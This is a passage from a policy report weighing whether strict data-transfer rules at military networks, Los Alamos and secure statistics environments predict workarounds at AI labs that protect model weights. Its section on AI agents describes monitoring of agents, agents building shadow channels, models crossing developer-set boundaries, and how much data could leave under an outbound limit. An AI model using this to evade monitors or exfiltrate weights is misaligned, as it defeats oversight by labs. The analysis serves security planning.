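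This CD burning may have fallen outside the 2010 order. Someone bringing software *into* a classified network writes the disc on an unclassified machine, which the order did not cover. Mohseni does not say which direction most of the discs went or how many there were.

Still, programmers resemble AI researchers more closely than most SIPRNet users do, and they waited a long time for a better method. Cross-domain solutions had existed for decades by then, so the delay was in getting a suitable one approved and connected to their tools. DISA was promoting its own service and gave no figures for how much faster it was. It also didn't claim to have replaced CDs anywhere else in the military.

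### How common were workarounds?

The exceptions, the slow installation of monitoring software and the prolonged use of hand-carried discs are documented. There is much less evidence on how often people moved data without permission to get their work done.

The most direct official statement is in the Army agency's notice of December 2010: "Unauthorized data transfers routinely occur on classified networks using removable media". Webber's Air Force order contains almost the same sentence. Both officials were passing on Cyber Command's instructions and probably copied its wording, so the two statements are likely a single claim. That claim includes no numbers and does not distinguish spying from ordinary work, such as sending a map to the next unit.

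Several air bases did count violations of the flash drive ban:

- At Travis, monitoring found "a large number of violations" in early 2009, despite warnings.
- A week-long scan at Kadena Air Base in Japan caught more than 30 people, according to Kadena Air Base's *Network unplugged 18th CS officials zero in on USB policy violators*.
- A wing deployed abroad recorded 24 incidents one January, 11 in March, 17 in June and 4 in August, as Boutte, in *GWOT- Global War on Thumb Drives*, reports.

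These figures show that people kept breaking a well-publicized rule, but many of them were not moving files. The rule also banned plugging in a phone or music player to charge it. None of the three bases reported how many of its violations involved SIPRNet.

The deployed wing had put up posters, taped over the ports and made newcomers pass a quiz before they got an account. It locked violators' accounts until they had repeated their training and their commander had approved their return. Major Jeffrey Thompson, who led the wing's communications squadron, blamed "an overt disregard for network security". Yet he said that incidents rose sharply when new personnel arrived, which suggests that many people had not absorbed the rule or were still following habits from home. Staff who were deliberately working around the rule would more likely have become better at doing so the longer they stayed.

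The counts could also miss real workarounds. The wing told people to transfer files by CD, so software that looked for USB devices would not have flagged someone who burned a disc they shouldn't have. Garamone's report that users had found "alternative means" of moving data is also inconclusive, because those means may have been the CDs their commanders recommended.

The Defense Department probably has better evidence. Its Host Based Security System reports every blocked attempt to write to removable media, and a rising or falling number of attempts would help show whether users had accepted the rule. Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the software could report these attempts, but did not say how many it had recorded.

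## What happened when researchers worked under transfer rules

Most people on SIPRNet move finished information, such as maps and orders. Researchers at an AI lab write, run and change code, so they are more like the staff of a weapons laboratory or the analysts who study confidential records for a statistics office. Those two groups have worked under strict transfer rules for decades.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons. The University of California ran it for the US Energy Department for about six decades, and since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separate agency within the department, has overseen it. The lab's troubles have been unusually public, so there is more evidence about it than about better-run places.

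### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons codes

In the 1990s, the Los Alamos network had four sections, including one for secure work and one for open work. Wen Ho Lee wrote code in X Division, the group that designs thermonuclear weapons. He moved classified files from the secure section to a personal directory in the open one, then copied them onto tapes.

*FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (Dat, 2000) reports testimony that Lee sent files to a workstation in a trailer whose doors were often open around the clock. The colleague who used that workstation had written down his login name and password for Lee. In 1997, Lee copied more data at his own desk in X Division.

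The files came to 806 MB, the equivalent of about 400,000 pages. In their *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that the copying took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days, and that Lee removed classification markings and overrode default settings meant to prevent accidental transfers. The government learned about the tapes only in 1999, about six years after the first transfers.

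An outbound limit would not have helped much. At 32 kB per second, the limit in the worked example for a one-terabyte model, 806 MB can leave in about seven hours. Decades of work on weapons codes fit into a small file, and an AI lab's algorithmic secrets are similarly compact.

Lee's lawyer suggested that Lee might have been trying to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night. If so, this was a very reckless workaround. Stephen Younger, who ran the lab's weapons work, testified that there was never a reason to move a weapons code to an unclassified section.

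According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, prosecutors charged Lee with 59 felonies but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail before pleading guilty to one count. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000), he admitted knowing that he was not allowed to have the tape outside X Division. At least seven tapes were still missing, and Lee had just revealed that he had made copies. The FBI's lead agent also had to correct his own testimony about how Lee explained himself to the colleague with the workstation. Nobody has established whether convenience was Lee's real motive.

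### The hard drives behind the copier

The Energy Department tightened its rules after the Lee case and required key laboratory staff to take polygraph tests. On May 7, 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives of nuclear weapons data were missing from a vault. The drives belonged to an emergency team that disables nuclear devices. Under the lab's rules, staff had eight hours to report the loss, but senior managers did not hear about it until June 1. On June 16 investigators found the drives behind a photocopier, in a room they had already searched.

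In the Los Angeles Times article *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, an official guessed that someone had been afraid to come forward and had dropped the drives behind the copier. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, former members of Congress who reviewed the incident for the president, drew no conclusion about what had happened to the drives.

*Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) describes policies that were generally rigorous but so numerous that they risked being confusing. The rules changed often, sometimes within a single part of the lab, and managers did not consult the people affected. Some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, and presumably they were not allowed to leave the computer unattended. Anyone training AI models under such a rule would have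 the same problem immediately.

Baker and Hamilton also held two discussions with staff from X Division and the emergency team. One employee said the department had encouraged people to report more violations a few years earlier, but after reports rose sharply, officials "started coming after us". Another said they used to be willing to work with the security office but were now too scared. The comments were anonymous and came from people whose colleagues were under criminal investigation, so they may not represent the views of the whole lab.

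A harsher penalty should discourage people from breaking the rules, but it also gives them and their colleagues a reason to hide violations, which lowers the chance that anyone finds out. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that staff could report mistakes without fearing excessive punishment.

### A diskless plan that stalled

A diskless workstation has a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The computer is locked in a vault, so the user has nowhere to insert a disc or a drive. In August 2000 officials met at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, to discuss a plan to convert the whole nuclear weapons complex to diskless workstations. The conversion was supposed to take less than six months and cost $10 million to $15 million, according to a later letter from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

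NNSA shelved the plan. In a 2000 memo quoted in Nextgov's *Taming the wild west*, Peter Stockton, then an adviser to the energy secretary, blamed fears that the change would hurt morale. He wrote that NNSA had then proposed less secure alternatives that gave scientists more of what they wanted. By 2004 Los Alamos or NNSA was estimating a cost of $30 million to $40 million for that laboratory alone. In *POGO Letter to DOE Deputy Secretary McSlarrow, Chairman Barton and Representative DeGette*, Brian accused NNSA's facilities of routinely inflating the cost of things they did not want to do.

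Stockton had joined the watchdog group by then, so these accounts all come from one side of the argument. NNSA's administrator in 2004, who had not been at the agency in 2000, told Congress he did not know why the plan had stalled.

Los Alamos had not completely rejected the idea. In 2002 Chris Kemper, a deputy director of computing there, told a conference that employees in classified offices were working at desks without disk drives, so they no longer had to check at the end of the day that they had locked their drives up. "They put their pencil down and go home," he said, as quoted in Government Executive's *Nuclear lab balances security and worker productivity*. He thought productivity had risen, but he was promoting his own department's work and gave no measurements.

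But the explanation is plausible. Diskless workstations removed a daily chore as well as a security risk. If Lee's lawyer was right about the safe, they would have removed the reason for the workaround too.

### The Hamre commission

In October 2000 the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, to lead a wider review of science and security at all the department's laboratories. Hamre's 19-member Commission on Science and Security reported in 2002. The scientists it met accepted that protecting national secrets was important, and the security officials accepted that scientists needed outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about what needed protecting, how much, and how.

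The commission concluded that the department's practices were putting both its security and its science at risk:

- Security staff and scientists had largely stopped working together.
- The security system ran on paper and manual labor, which buried scientists and managers in unnecessary administrative work.
- The department had no consistent way to decide which assets needed the most protection, and it did not consider what security measures cost in lost research.

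UPI (2002) summarized the commission's report as warning of a threat to scientific creativity. But the executive summary contains no estimate of the hours scientists lost or the projects they dropped. The findings are the judgments of experienced people who visited the laboratories and saw a problem of distrust as much as delay.

Hamre explained the distrust in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Security staff thought scientists did not appreciate the threats, so they wrote detailed rules. Scientists thought the rules were meant to demonstrate compliance and did little to protect secrets. The department had also applied its new measures to laboratories that did hardly any secret work. Hamre compared the sensitive work to a few islands in an ocean of ordinary science, and wanted the department to guard the islands well rather than the whole ocean.

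Hamre was convinced that scientists would protect secrets if the procedures were clear and the scientists had a say in them. But he said they reacted like anyone else to rules that were arbitrary and "easily subverted or skirted". He did not describe how people at the laboratories got around the rules, or how many did.

The department said it had begun to act on 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations (AIP).

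### Missing disks, real and imaginary

Los Alamos had more than 80,000 classified disks, drives and similar items in 2003. Late that year it lost track of ten disks. *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that lab officials thought staff had probably destroyed them as planned without logging it. The university ordered employees to stop handling classified disks while they retrained, which it expected to take about two weeks.

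The lab then moved much of its data onto secure networks and destroyed the old media, which reduced the total to about 35,000 items. That was the most useful thing it did, because a person had to store, sign out and count each item. At ten seconds per item, counting 80,000 items would take 222 hours.

On July 7, 2004, an inventory showed that two more disks were missing. The lab's director, Peter Nanos, suspended nearly all work on July 16. He blamed employees who ignored the rules, "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The lab suspended 19 people in connection with the disks. Thousands of employees searched more than 2,000 safes and vaults.

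The disks had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that two employees had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks without taking an inventory. The lab fired both and said it might have solved the mystery quickly if they had not done so.

Signing for a count that nobody made looks very much like a workaround, although the lab did not say why it happened. It resembles the hospital nurses' scanning of copied patient bar codes, because both left a record that looked normal. The inventory was meant to show managers when something was missing, but the false count made it appear that two disks were missing, and the lab nearly shut down to look for them.

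That same summer, lab officials confirmed that some employees had been e-mailing classified information from unclassified computers for several months. This could have been a shadow channel, since several people used the same unapproved route over a long period. But Nextgov does not report whether they knew the information was classified, so the e-mails may have been a series of accidents. Diskless computers would not have stopped them in either case.

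### What the stoppage cost

On July 23 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, halted all work with classified removable media across the department. Each site had to count its media, put them under the control of trained custodians and set up a formal checkout process. The deputy secretary had to personally approve exceptions and restarts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). The order affected fewer people where access was already narrow, as at Livermore, where only 876 of more than 9,000 workers had access to such media (CBS News, in *Shakeup At Nuclear Weapons Labs*).

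At Los Alamos the stoppage was much broader because it was also a response to safety problems, including a recent laser accident that partly blinded a student. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the lab sorted its work into 384 activities and restarted them by level of risk.

| Type of work | Activities | When almost all had restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as office work and unclassified computing | 341 | Mid-August 2004 |
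| Moderate risk, such as light laboratory work | 25 | November 2004 |
| High risk, including nuclear materials and classified removable media | 18 | February 2005 |

A few hazardous activities had exceptions to continue under special supervision, and did not return to normal until May 2005.

The lab estimated the cost at $121 million. NNSA estimated $370 million, which it considered an upper limit. Most of the difference came from how they counted. Suppose a team costs $10,000 a day in wages, and only the riskiest tenth of its work is still suspended. The lab would count $1,000 a day, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until everything had restarted. NNSA also included much more of the cost of management and support staff.

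GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that nobody could work out the true cost, because the lab did not start recording the time people spent on the stoppage until January 2005. Both figures also include safety reviews, training and work that stopped for other reasons, so neither is the cost of the media rules alone.

Some of the delays came directly from losing access to removable media. Los Alamos used these media to exchange data with Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. Without them, Pantex finished its hazard studies about three months late for one weapon and six months late for another. Livermore was waiting for detonators and for historical data stored on the same kind of media, and its detonator checks probably fell a year behind.

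Stopping work across the whole lab disrupted other programs. Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, could not build 300 neutron generators, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Delays to a plant for dismantling weapon cores cost an estimated $14 million.

Yet almost all the programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the weapons program changed only one major delivery date. Managers achieved this partly by cutting less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyze results. Scientists who could not do their usual experiments wrote papers or caught up on other work. Basic research suffered least, because it had few fixed deadlines.

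The lab also granted exceptions from the start. It let staff ship a fuel assembly to France, which officials said avoided a several-year delay and $1 billion in costs, and let one employee stay in Greece to calibrate radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics. Managers also sent some staff to work at other laboratories. The lab approved these arrangements openly, so they were not workarounds in the sense used for weight enclaves. They show that managers will grant exceptions even to a rule that leaves almost no room for them when the alternative is expensive enough.

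### Diskless at last, mostly

In May 2004, two months before the stoppage, Abraham had called for diskless workstations in all the department's laboratories within five years. Some experts thought five years was too slow, and one thought it might take ten years.

By March 2008 Los Alamos was ahead of its interim target for switching to diskless computers and expected to finish converting its classified offices by September 30, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008). Data could still go onto removable media, but only in places with controlled access. In one weapons group with 1,566 classified users, only the computers that controlled machines still had disks (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Medialess Computing*).

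For each exemption request, the lab considered whether it could eliminate the workstation or move its users, whether the need justified the expense, and whether the exemption had to be permanent. This is better than asking whether the user has a good reason, because most users will have one.

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that the number of classified items had fallen to just over 4,300, about 95% below the 2003 level. This reduction was large and lasting, the opposite of erosion. But it took eight years from the original plan, which allowed six months, and was mandated only after several public embarrassments.

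Meanwhile, in October 2006, officials discovered another breach, in which a contract employee copied classified information to a USB drive and took it out of the lab. POGO's letter says NNSA was then putting glue into USB ports as a stopgap.

GAO also mentions 57 incidents in recent years that compromised or might have compromised classified information at the lab, 37 of them in the most serious category. It does not separate workarounds from accidents and theft. Neither the two GAO reports nor Baker and Hamilton's review measured how often scientists worked around the rules. The evidence for workarounds at Los Alamos therefore consists of a few cases that became scandals, from which we can learn very little about everyday practice.

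### Civilian research on confidential data

Statistics offices and health services hold tax, employment and medical records that researchers want to study but should not take home. Many of these organizations, including the UK's Office for National Statistics, let approved analysts work in a secure computing environment. Analysts can see the data and run code on it, but can't download anything or copy results to another computer.

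To take a result out, the analyst submits it to staff, who look for anything that could identify a person or a company, such as a table cell that describes only two people or a total that comes almost entirely from one company. If they find a problem, the analyst has to merge categories, round the numbers or drop the result. Otherwise, staff release it.

Checkers also have to consider what they have already released. Suppose one table gives the average salary of 11 employees as £40,000, and a later one gives the average for ten of them as £37,000. The totals are £440,000 and £370,000, so the missing employee earns £70,000. Either table might be safe by itself. The SL5 draft raises concerns about composition attacks, which work in much the same way.

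A check of this kind often takes days. That is annoying for an analyst who notices a mislabeled chart after submitting it, but tolerable for a paper that takes a year to write. Analysts can wait less often by doing all their exploring inside and requesting only final results. A project that needs five rounds of release, at two working days each, involves ten working days of waiting, while an analyst who requested every intermediate result could easily wait for months.

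This only works because analysts can explore the data interactively, which the SL5 draft would not allow inside a weight enclave.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, is closer to the SL5 draft. Researchers write code using dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records, which they can't browse. Staff check the results before release. Researchers can catch most ordinary bugs on the dummy data, but they can't discover odd patterns that appear only in the real records. An interpretability researcher would face the same limitation when testing code on a small model.

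Automated checks can do part of the work. ACRO, an open-source tool, runs alongside an analyst's own code and tests tables and statistical models against rules such as a minimum number of people per cell. It marks each result as passing, failing or needing review. If a result fails, the analyst can request an exception with a reason, and a person makes the final decision. The analyst learns about most problems immediately instead of days later, and staff can focus on the difficult cases.

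Such a tool needs a rule for recognizing dangerous results. That rule is easy to write for a table cell with two people in it, but much harder for stolen weights hidden in a transcript or a sentence that reveals how a model was trained.

Human reviewers could not keep up with an AI lab's output either. One person reading about 330 tokens a minute would need more than 12 working years to get through the 10,000 evaluation transcripts in the earlier example.

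Unlawfully disclosing personal information from official statistics can bring up to two years in prison in Britain, and unlawfully disclosing confidential statistical data can bring up to five in the United States. An analyst who misuses confidential records can also lose access to them, which might end a research project.

Workarounds are still easy. Someone working remotely can write down a number from the screen or photograph a chart, and may see no harm in telling a co-author that an effect was positive before the official release. A log of release requests cannot record any of this. It can show how many results staff refused, but only among those that analysts submitted through the approved route.

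### How the two settings compare

| | Los Alamos | Civilian research environments |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of output | Large: over 80,000 classified items in 2003, some holding entire collections of data | Small: mostly tables, charts and statistical estimates that a person can read |
| Tolerance of delay | Low for weapons with delivery dates, higher for basic research | Fairly high, because most projects last months or years |
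| Penalties | Suspension, dismissal and prosecution, all of which happened | Loss of access, and prison for some disclosures |
| Signs of workarounds | Weapons codes moved to an open network (motive disputed), and an inventory signed without a count | Copying from the screen is easy, but release logs do not capture it |

Penalties are harsh in both settings, so they do not explain much of the difference. The volume of output probably matters more. Civilian analysts need to take out only a small summary of the data, so staff can inspect all of it. Los Alamos had to move whole datasets between its own offices and to other sites, and for years it tried to keep count of tens of thousands of objects that held the data. Its position improved when it moved the data onto secure networks and no longer needed most of those objects.

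## Does this record predict what AI labs will do?

The case for expecting the same trouble at AI labs is an argument from analogy:

1. Organizations that imposed strict transfer rules ended up with exceptions and workarounds.
2. This happened because people often needed to move data, the approved way was slow, and an easier way was available.
3. Researchers who work with a weight enclave will have the same needs and delays, and some easier routes of their own.
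4. So labs that adopt strict rules will end up with exceptions and workarounds too.

The argument makes a convincing case that labs will grant exceptions to the rules, and a reasonable case that researchers will use workarounds to move results or code. It makes a weak case that researchers will set up an unofficial channel for moving whole models, which is what the rules exist to prevent.

### Failures become public

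This record can greatly overstate how common workarounds are, because a network whose users follow the rules doesn't get a Senate hearing. Suppose 100 organizations have strict transfer rules and 20 of them have a serious problem with workarounds. If half of those problems become public, while only one in 20 of the other organizations gets any attention, an outsider will hear about ten organizations with the problem and four without it, so the problem will seem to affect 71% of organizations instead of 20%.

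Much of the evidence from SIPRNet, Los Alamos and the NSA came out because of a scandal. The hospital study and the interviews at a multinational did not start from a scandal and still found plenty of workarounds, but neither workplace had anything like SL5's vetting or physical controls. The figure of 12% for SIPRNet machines that could still write to removable media is also less skewed by scandal, because it covers every machine on a very large network, not just the ones that caused trouble.

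Exceptions appear almost everywhere in this evidence, and rule-makers often planned for them. Clear cases of shadow channels are much rarer. One is nurses copying bar codes, and the e-mails at Los Alamos may be another.

The record includes successes as well as failures. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that nobody has set off a stolen nuclear weapon in New York or San Francisco. He also mentions the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organizations that browsers rely on to confirm that a website is genuine. A thief could do billions of dollars of damage with those keys, but companies routinely keep them safe.

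These examples show that strict protection can last, but they also fit the pressure model. A warhead spends nearly all its time in storage, a root key signs something only occasionally, and very few people need access to either. Brundage concedes that nuclear weapons are not in constant use, but points out that planners still have to keep them ready. A lab's researchers, however, would want to use a covered model all day.

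### Need, delay and easy routes as causes

The best evidence about causes comes from differences within one organization. On SIPRNet, the machines that kept write access were mostly in deployed areas, where connections were poor and people relied on discs. Los Alamos needed far fewer disks and drives once staff could reach the data over a secure network. Analysts who use confidential statistics tolerate slow release checks because they can explore the data inside the secure system.

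Violations had other causes too. Some of the people who broke the military's flash drive bans were charging phones, and many had only just arrived. A lab that eliminated every delay would still have some violations, and the record doesn't show how many more it would have if the delays doubled. Need, delay and easy routes can be used to rank tasks by how likely people are to break the rules, but not to estimate how often they will.

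### What labs lack

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart named several government practices that she thought would not work at AI labs:

- Security clearances take too long.
- Labs cannot restrict themselves to US citizens, because a very large share of their technical staff are not citizens and some may be impossible to replace.
- Extreme compartmentalization, in which people know only about their own part of a project, would cost too much productivity.
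- Few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

Clearances and citizenship rules are meant to keep spies out, so a lab without them is more exposed to theft. Unlike these measures, compartmentalization and remote sites also make ordinary work harder, so a lab that avoids them gives its staff fewer reasons to look for workarounds.

Thiergart may have been too pessimistic about compartmentalization. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had restricted the sharing of code and data, and even conversations, between teams while it developed its o1 model. OpenAI remained one of the leading labs, so the burden was evidently bearable for at least one project.

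The SL5 draft replaces government clearances with private background checks and close monitoring of staff. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow enough monitoring. The draft would also let a lab's own chief security officer certify its secure rooms, whereas SIPRNet has inspectors who use a checklist. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance self-certification provides.

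**Penalties** would also be lighter at AI labs. Airmen who used removable media on SIPRNet risked a court-martial. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, but a researcher who sidesteps a company's transfer rule to finish an experiment probably risks a reprimand or, at worst, dismissal. That may not worry someone with offers from other labs very much. It is unclear how much this matters, since the harsh penalties at Los Alamos also seem to have made people keep quiet about mistakes.

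**Competition** makes every hour of delay matter more. Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Suppose a lab has a three-month lead over a rival that works at the same pace. If security rules slow the lab by 20% and the rival doesn't slow down, the lead is gone in 15 months. If they slow it by 50%, which Brundage calls untenable, the lead is gone in six months. Brundage thinks that most single measures would slow a lab much less than this, but that introducing them all at once would be quite disruptive. Adopting the SL5 draft within six months would come close to introducing them all at once.

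Sella Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its systems, but bears the whole competitive disadvantage if it invests in security and its rivals don't. So when a research director asks for an exception because a rival is catching up this quarter, the security chief can only answer with the risk of a theft that may never happen.

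AI researchers can also leave for a competing lab with looser rules, while Defense Department analysts have no equivalent competitor to join. Almost anyone who stays on an AI research team could write software to get around a transfer limit, or ask a coding agent to write it, whereas few SIPRNet users could have written such software.

### What labs have in their favor

A lab has one main asset to protect, its model weights, which are large and easy to count. In 2003 Los Alamos had to keep track of more than 80,000 small objects. A lab may have many checkpoints, but they are files on servers it controls, and software can count them every night. SIPRNet had about 2,000 locations, while a lab would have a handful of enclaves.

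This advantage does not extend to research ideas. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a company can centralize weights on secure servers, but its techniques also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. They expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply when a lab tries to protect its techniques than when it protects its weights.

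Labs also employ people who can rebuild the way they work, and OpenAI had to do this quickly in the summer of 2026. It had just had a security incident and had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the affected workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others had to change first.

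The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold and a significant number of Astra workloads had not resumed. OpenAI said the cost and delays to its research were great.

This is the closest we have to a direct test of the analogy, and the result is mildly encouraging. A company in a very competitive market stopped valuable work and moved it into more isolated systems, and it did not mention any general exemption for urgent projects in its account. It chose to move safety and alignment work first, which suggests such work does not have to suffer most.

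But OpenAI would be unlikely to publish a list of its workarounds, and people are more patient with strict rules just after an incident. The NSA was also strict at first, but later allowed more people to transfer data. OpenAI's new rules were also mainly about containing models and untrusted code, and included nothing as inconvenient to researchers as a ban on interactive coding.

Anthropic is testing how extreme security affects its work before committing to it. In a version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In an October 19 update, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and had spent most of the effort running workloads there to see how much productivity it would lose. It had not built matching physical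 security, but it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

### Brundage's case for protecting weights

People find a rule easier to follow if they think it is worth the trouble. Brundage's essay is a reply to "security doomers", people who believe that labs cannot protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much. He accepts much of their argument, including that attackers need to succeed only once and that employees grumble even about using a company phone.

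He disagrees with them about what a lab has to protect. He would not try to protect most algorithmic secrets, because someone can memorize one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are a better candidate for protection because they are large and almost nobody needs them directly. Customers and most researchers need only the model's answers.

One objection is that rivals can catch up without stealing weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that worked much like OpenAI's o1, reportedly built for a few million dollars, and a competitor can also train a model on another model's answers. Brundage replied that DeepSeek's real costs were far higher and that its model still did worse than OpenAI's best on several tests. He also argued that some weights would always be worth protecting, even if most were not. If imitators need only a few months to catch up, stolen weights lose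 value quickly, and researchers will find it harder to see why they should wait two days for a signature.

Brundage imagines a data center where several people have to approve any transfer of weights. Approved kinds of questions and answers pass through up to a daily limit, and anything else triggers a careful review. The company can choose how much convenience to give up for security with each model. That flexibility would limit the inconvenience, but it would also let managers loosen security whenever a deadline approached.

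His argument supports narrower rules than those in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a covered model's outputs and the software used to create it, as well as its weights. The relatively few people who need the weights are among those whose work the draft obstructs most. A lab could handle their exceptions individually, but those exceptions would be the most dangerous.

### How labs have treated their own rules

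Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Most of the changes don't concern moving data, but they show what one lab did when its own rules became awkward.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushed evaluations were worse. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking.

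On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote on which attackers its next security standard had to stop. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic introduced its outbound limits, which are part of that standard, later that month. The amendment could be called an honest correction of a promise the company could not keep, but it also formally relaxed the rule just before it began to apply.

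Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it wrote that it "cannot commit to following" alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from the research organization GovAI, describes a second reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of capability, because the declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

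The SL5 draft would create the same incentive, because each lab designates its own covered models. If designation means that a team loses its notebooks and has to wait for signatures, people will find reasons why the next model falls just short of the threshold. They may be right, since such judgments are difficult. But a model that ought to be in an enclave would be outside it, without anyone having broken a rule or asked for an exception.

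Formal changes are easier to see than exceptions. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is a public archive of security and safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, but an exception may be recorded only in an e-mail from the head of security.

OpenAI's history contains a possible hint that its limits on internet access weakened. In July 2025 SiliconANGLE described a policy of denying internet connections by default on the company's internal systems. A year later, some runs in its research clusters had tools that could reach the internet. Exceptions may have accumulated in between, or the policy may never have covered those clusters.

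### AI agents

AI agents now do much of the research at frontier labs, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft with such a lab in mind. How nurses, soldiers and weapons scientists have behaved is an imperfect guide to what agents will do.

Agents make far more requests than people do. In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model, the outbound limit left room for about 160 agents writing around the clock. If each needed one approval an hour, the lab would have 3,840 requests a day. At two minutes per request, that is 128 hours of reviewing, or 16 full-time reviewers, and 32 if two people had to review each request. If compression raised the number of agents to 3,500, the two-person rule would require 700 reviewers. No lab will hire 700 people to review requests, so it will either automate the decision or issue blanket approvals for whole classes of requests. People are likely to use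 these standing exceptions for requests they were not meant to cover.

Penalties don't work on agents either, because nobody can dismiss or prosecute one. The expected penalty in the pressure model therefore disappears unless it falls on the person who launched the agent. Agents also make shadow channels easier to create, because a script that would take a researcher an afternoon may take an agent a few minutes. The researcher might not know the script exists. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AI models have also crossed boundaries that developers set for them during testing.

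However, a lab can watch agents far more closely than it can watch its employees. OpenAI runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token it writes, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

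If an agent in an enclave misused the whole outbound limit for that hour, it could send out about 114 MB. This is enough for any algorithmic secret and many adapters, but only about a ten-thousandth of the weights. Combining monitoring with a hardware limit therefore protects whole models well, but small files much less.

### A forecast by task

The forecast below covers the first year at a lab that applies the SL5 draft as written to its best models, without new tools to make the work easier. Each probability is the author's rough estimate of the chance that the named result will be the main one for that task. Someone else could reasonably put most of them 15 or 20 points higher or lower.

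| Task | Likely result | Probability (author's estimate) | Reason | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model across several enclaves | Work dropped | 75% | No permitted route is fast enough, so the lab trains in one building | A request to count neighboring buildings as one facility |
| Exploring a covered model's internals | Formal exception to the ban on interactive coding | 60% | The data can't leave, and signing every question is too slow | A "temporary" notebook server that stays |
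| Debugging a covered model's training run | Formal exception for emergencies | 75% | Idle chips make each hour of delay very expensive | Emergency sessions that continue after the fault is fixed |
| Independent outside evaluation | Work dropped, with the lab's staff running the tests | 50% | Evaluators have little power to insist on access | Outside reports that cover only older models |
| Safety experiments that need the best model | Work moved inside | 55% | Many can run as signed programs, though fewer of them | Safety papers that rely on the previous generation |
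| Fine-tuning with new scoring code | Shadow channel for code | 50% | The need is frequent, and settings files can carry instructions | Settings files that grow longer and contain formulas |
| Importing jailbreaks and other attack data | Formal exception | 80% | The filter blocks exactly what the team needs | Exemptions for a whole team instead of one dataset |
| Installing outside software | Work moved inside, using a stock of approved packages | 65% | Most teams want the same popular packages | Copies of unapproved packages pasted into other projects |
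| Moving checkpoints between sites | Formal exception, as standing approval for regular shipments | 65% | The draft already allows drives, and separate approvals are tedious | More shipments each month, and drives that come back late |
| Studying evaluation transcripts inside the lab | Work moved inside, with samples sent out | 70% | Standard analysis software needs signing only once | One account that uses much of the allowance every night |
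| Fine-tuning with new settings only | Work moved inside | 90% | One approval covers many runs | Settings that the original approval did not list |
| Experiments on small models | Formal exception to the escort rule | 70% | The work can stay outside the enclave, but too few people can enter the rooms alone | Escorts who sign for rooms they have left |

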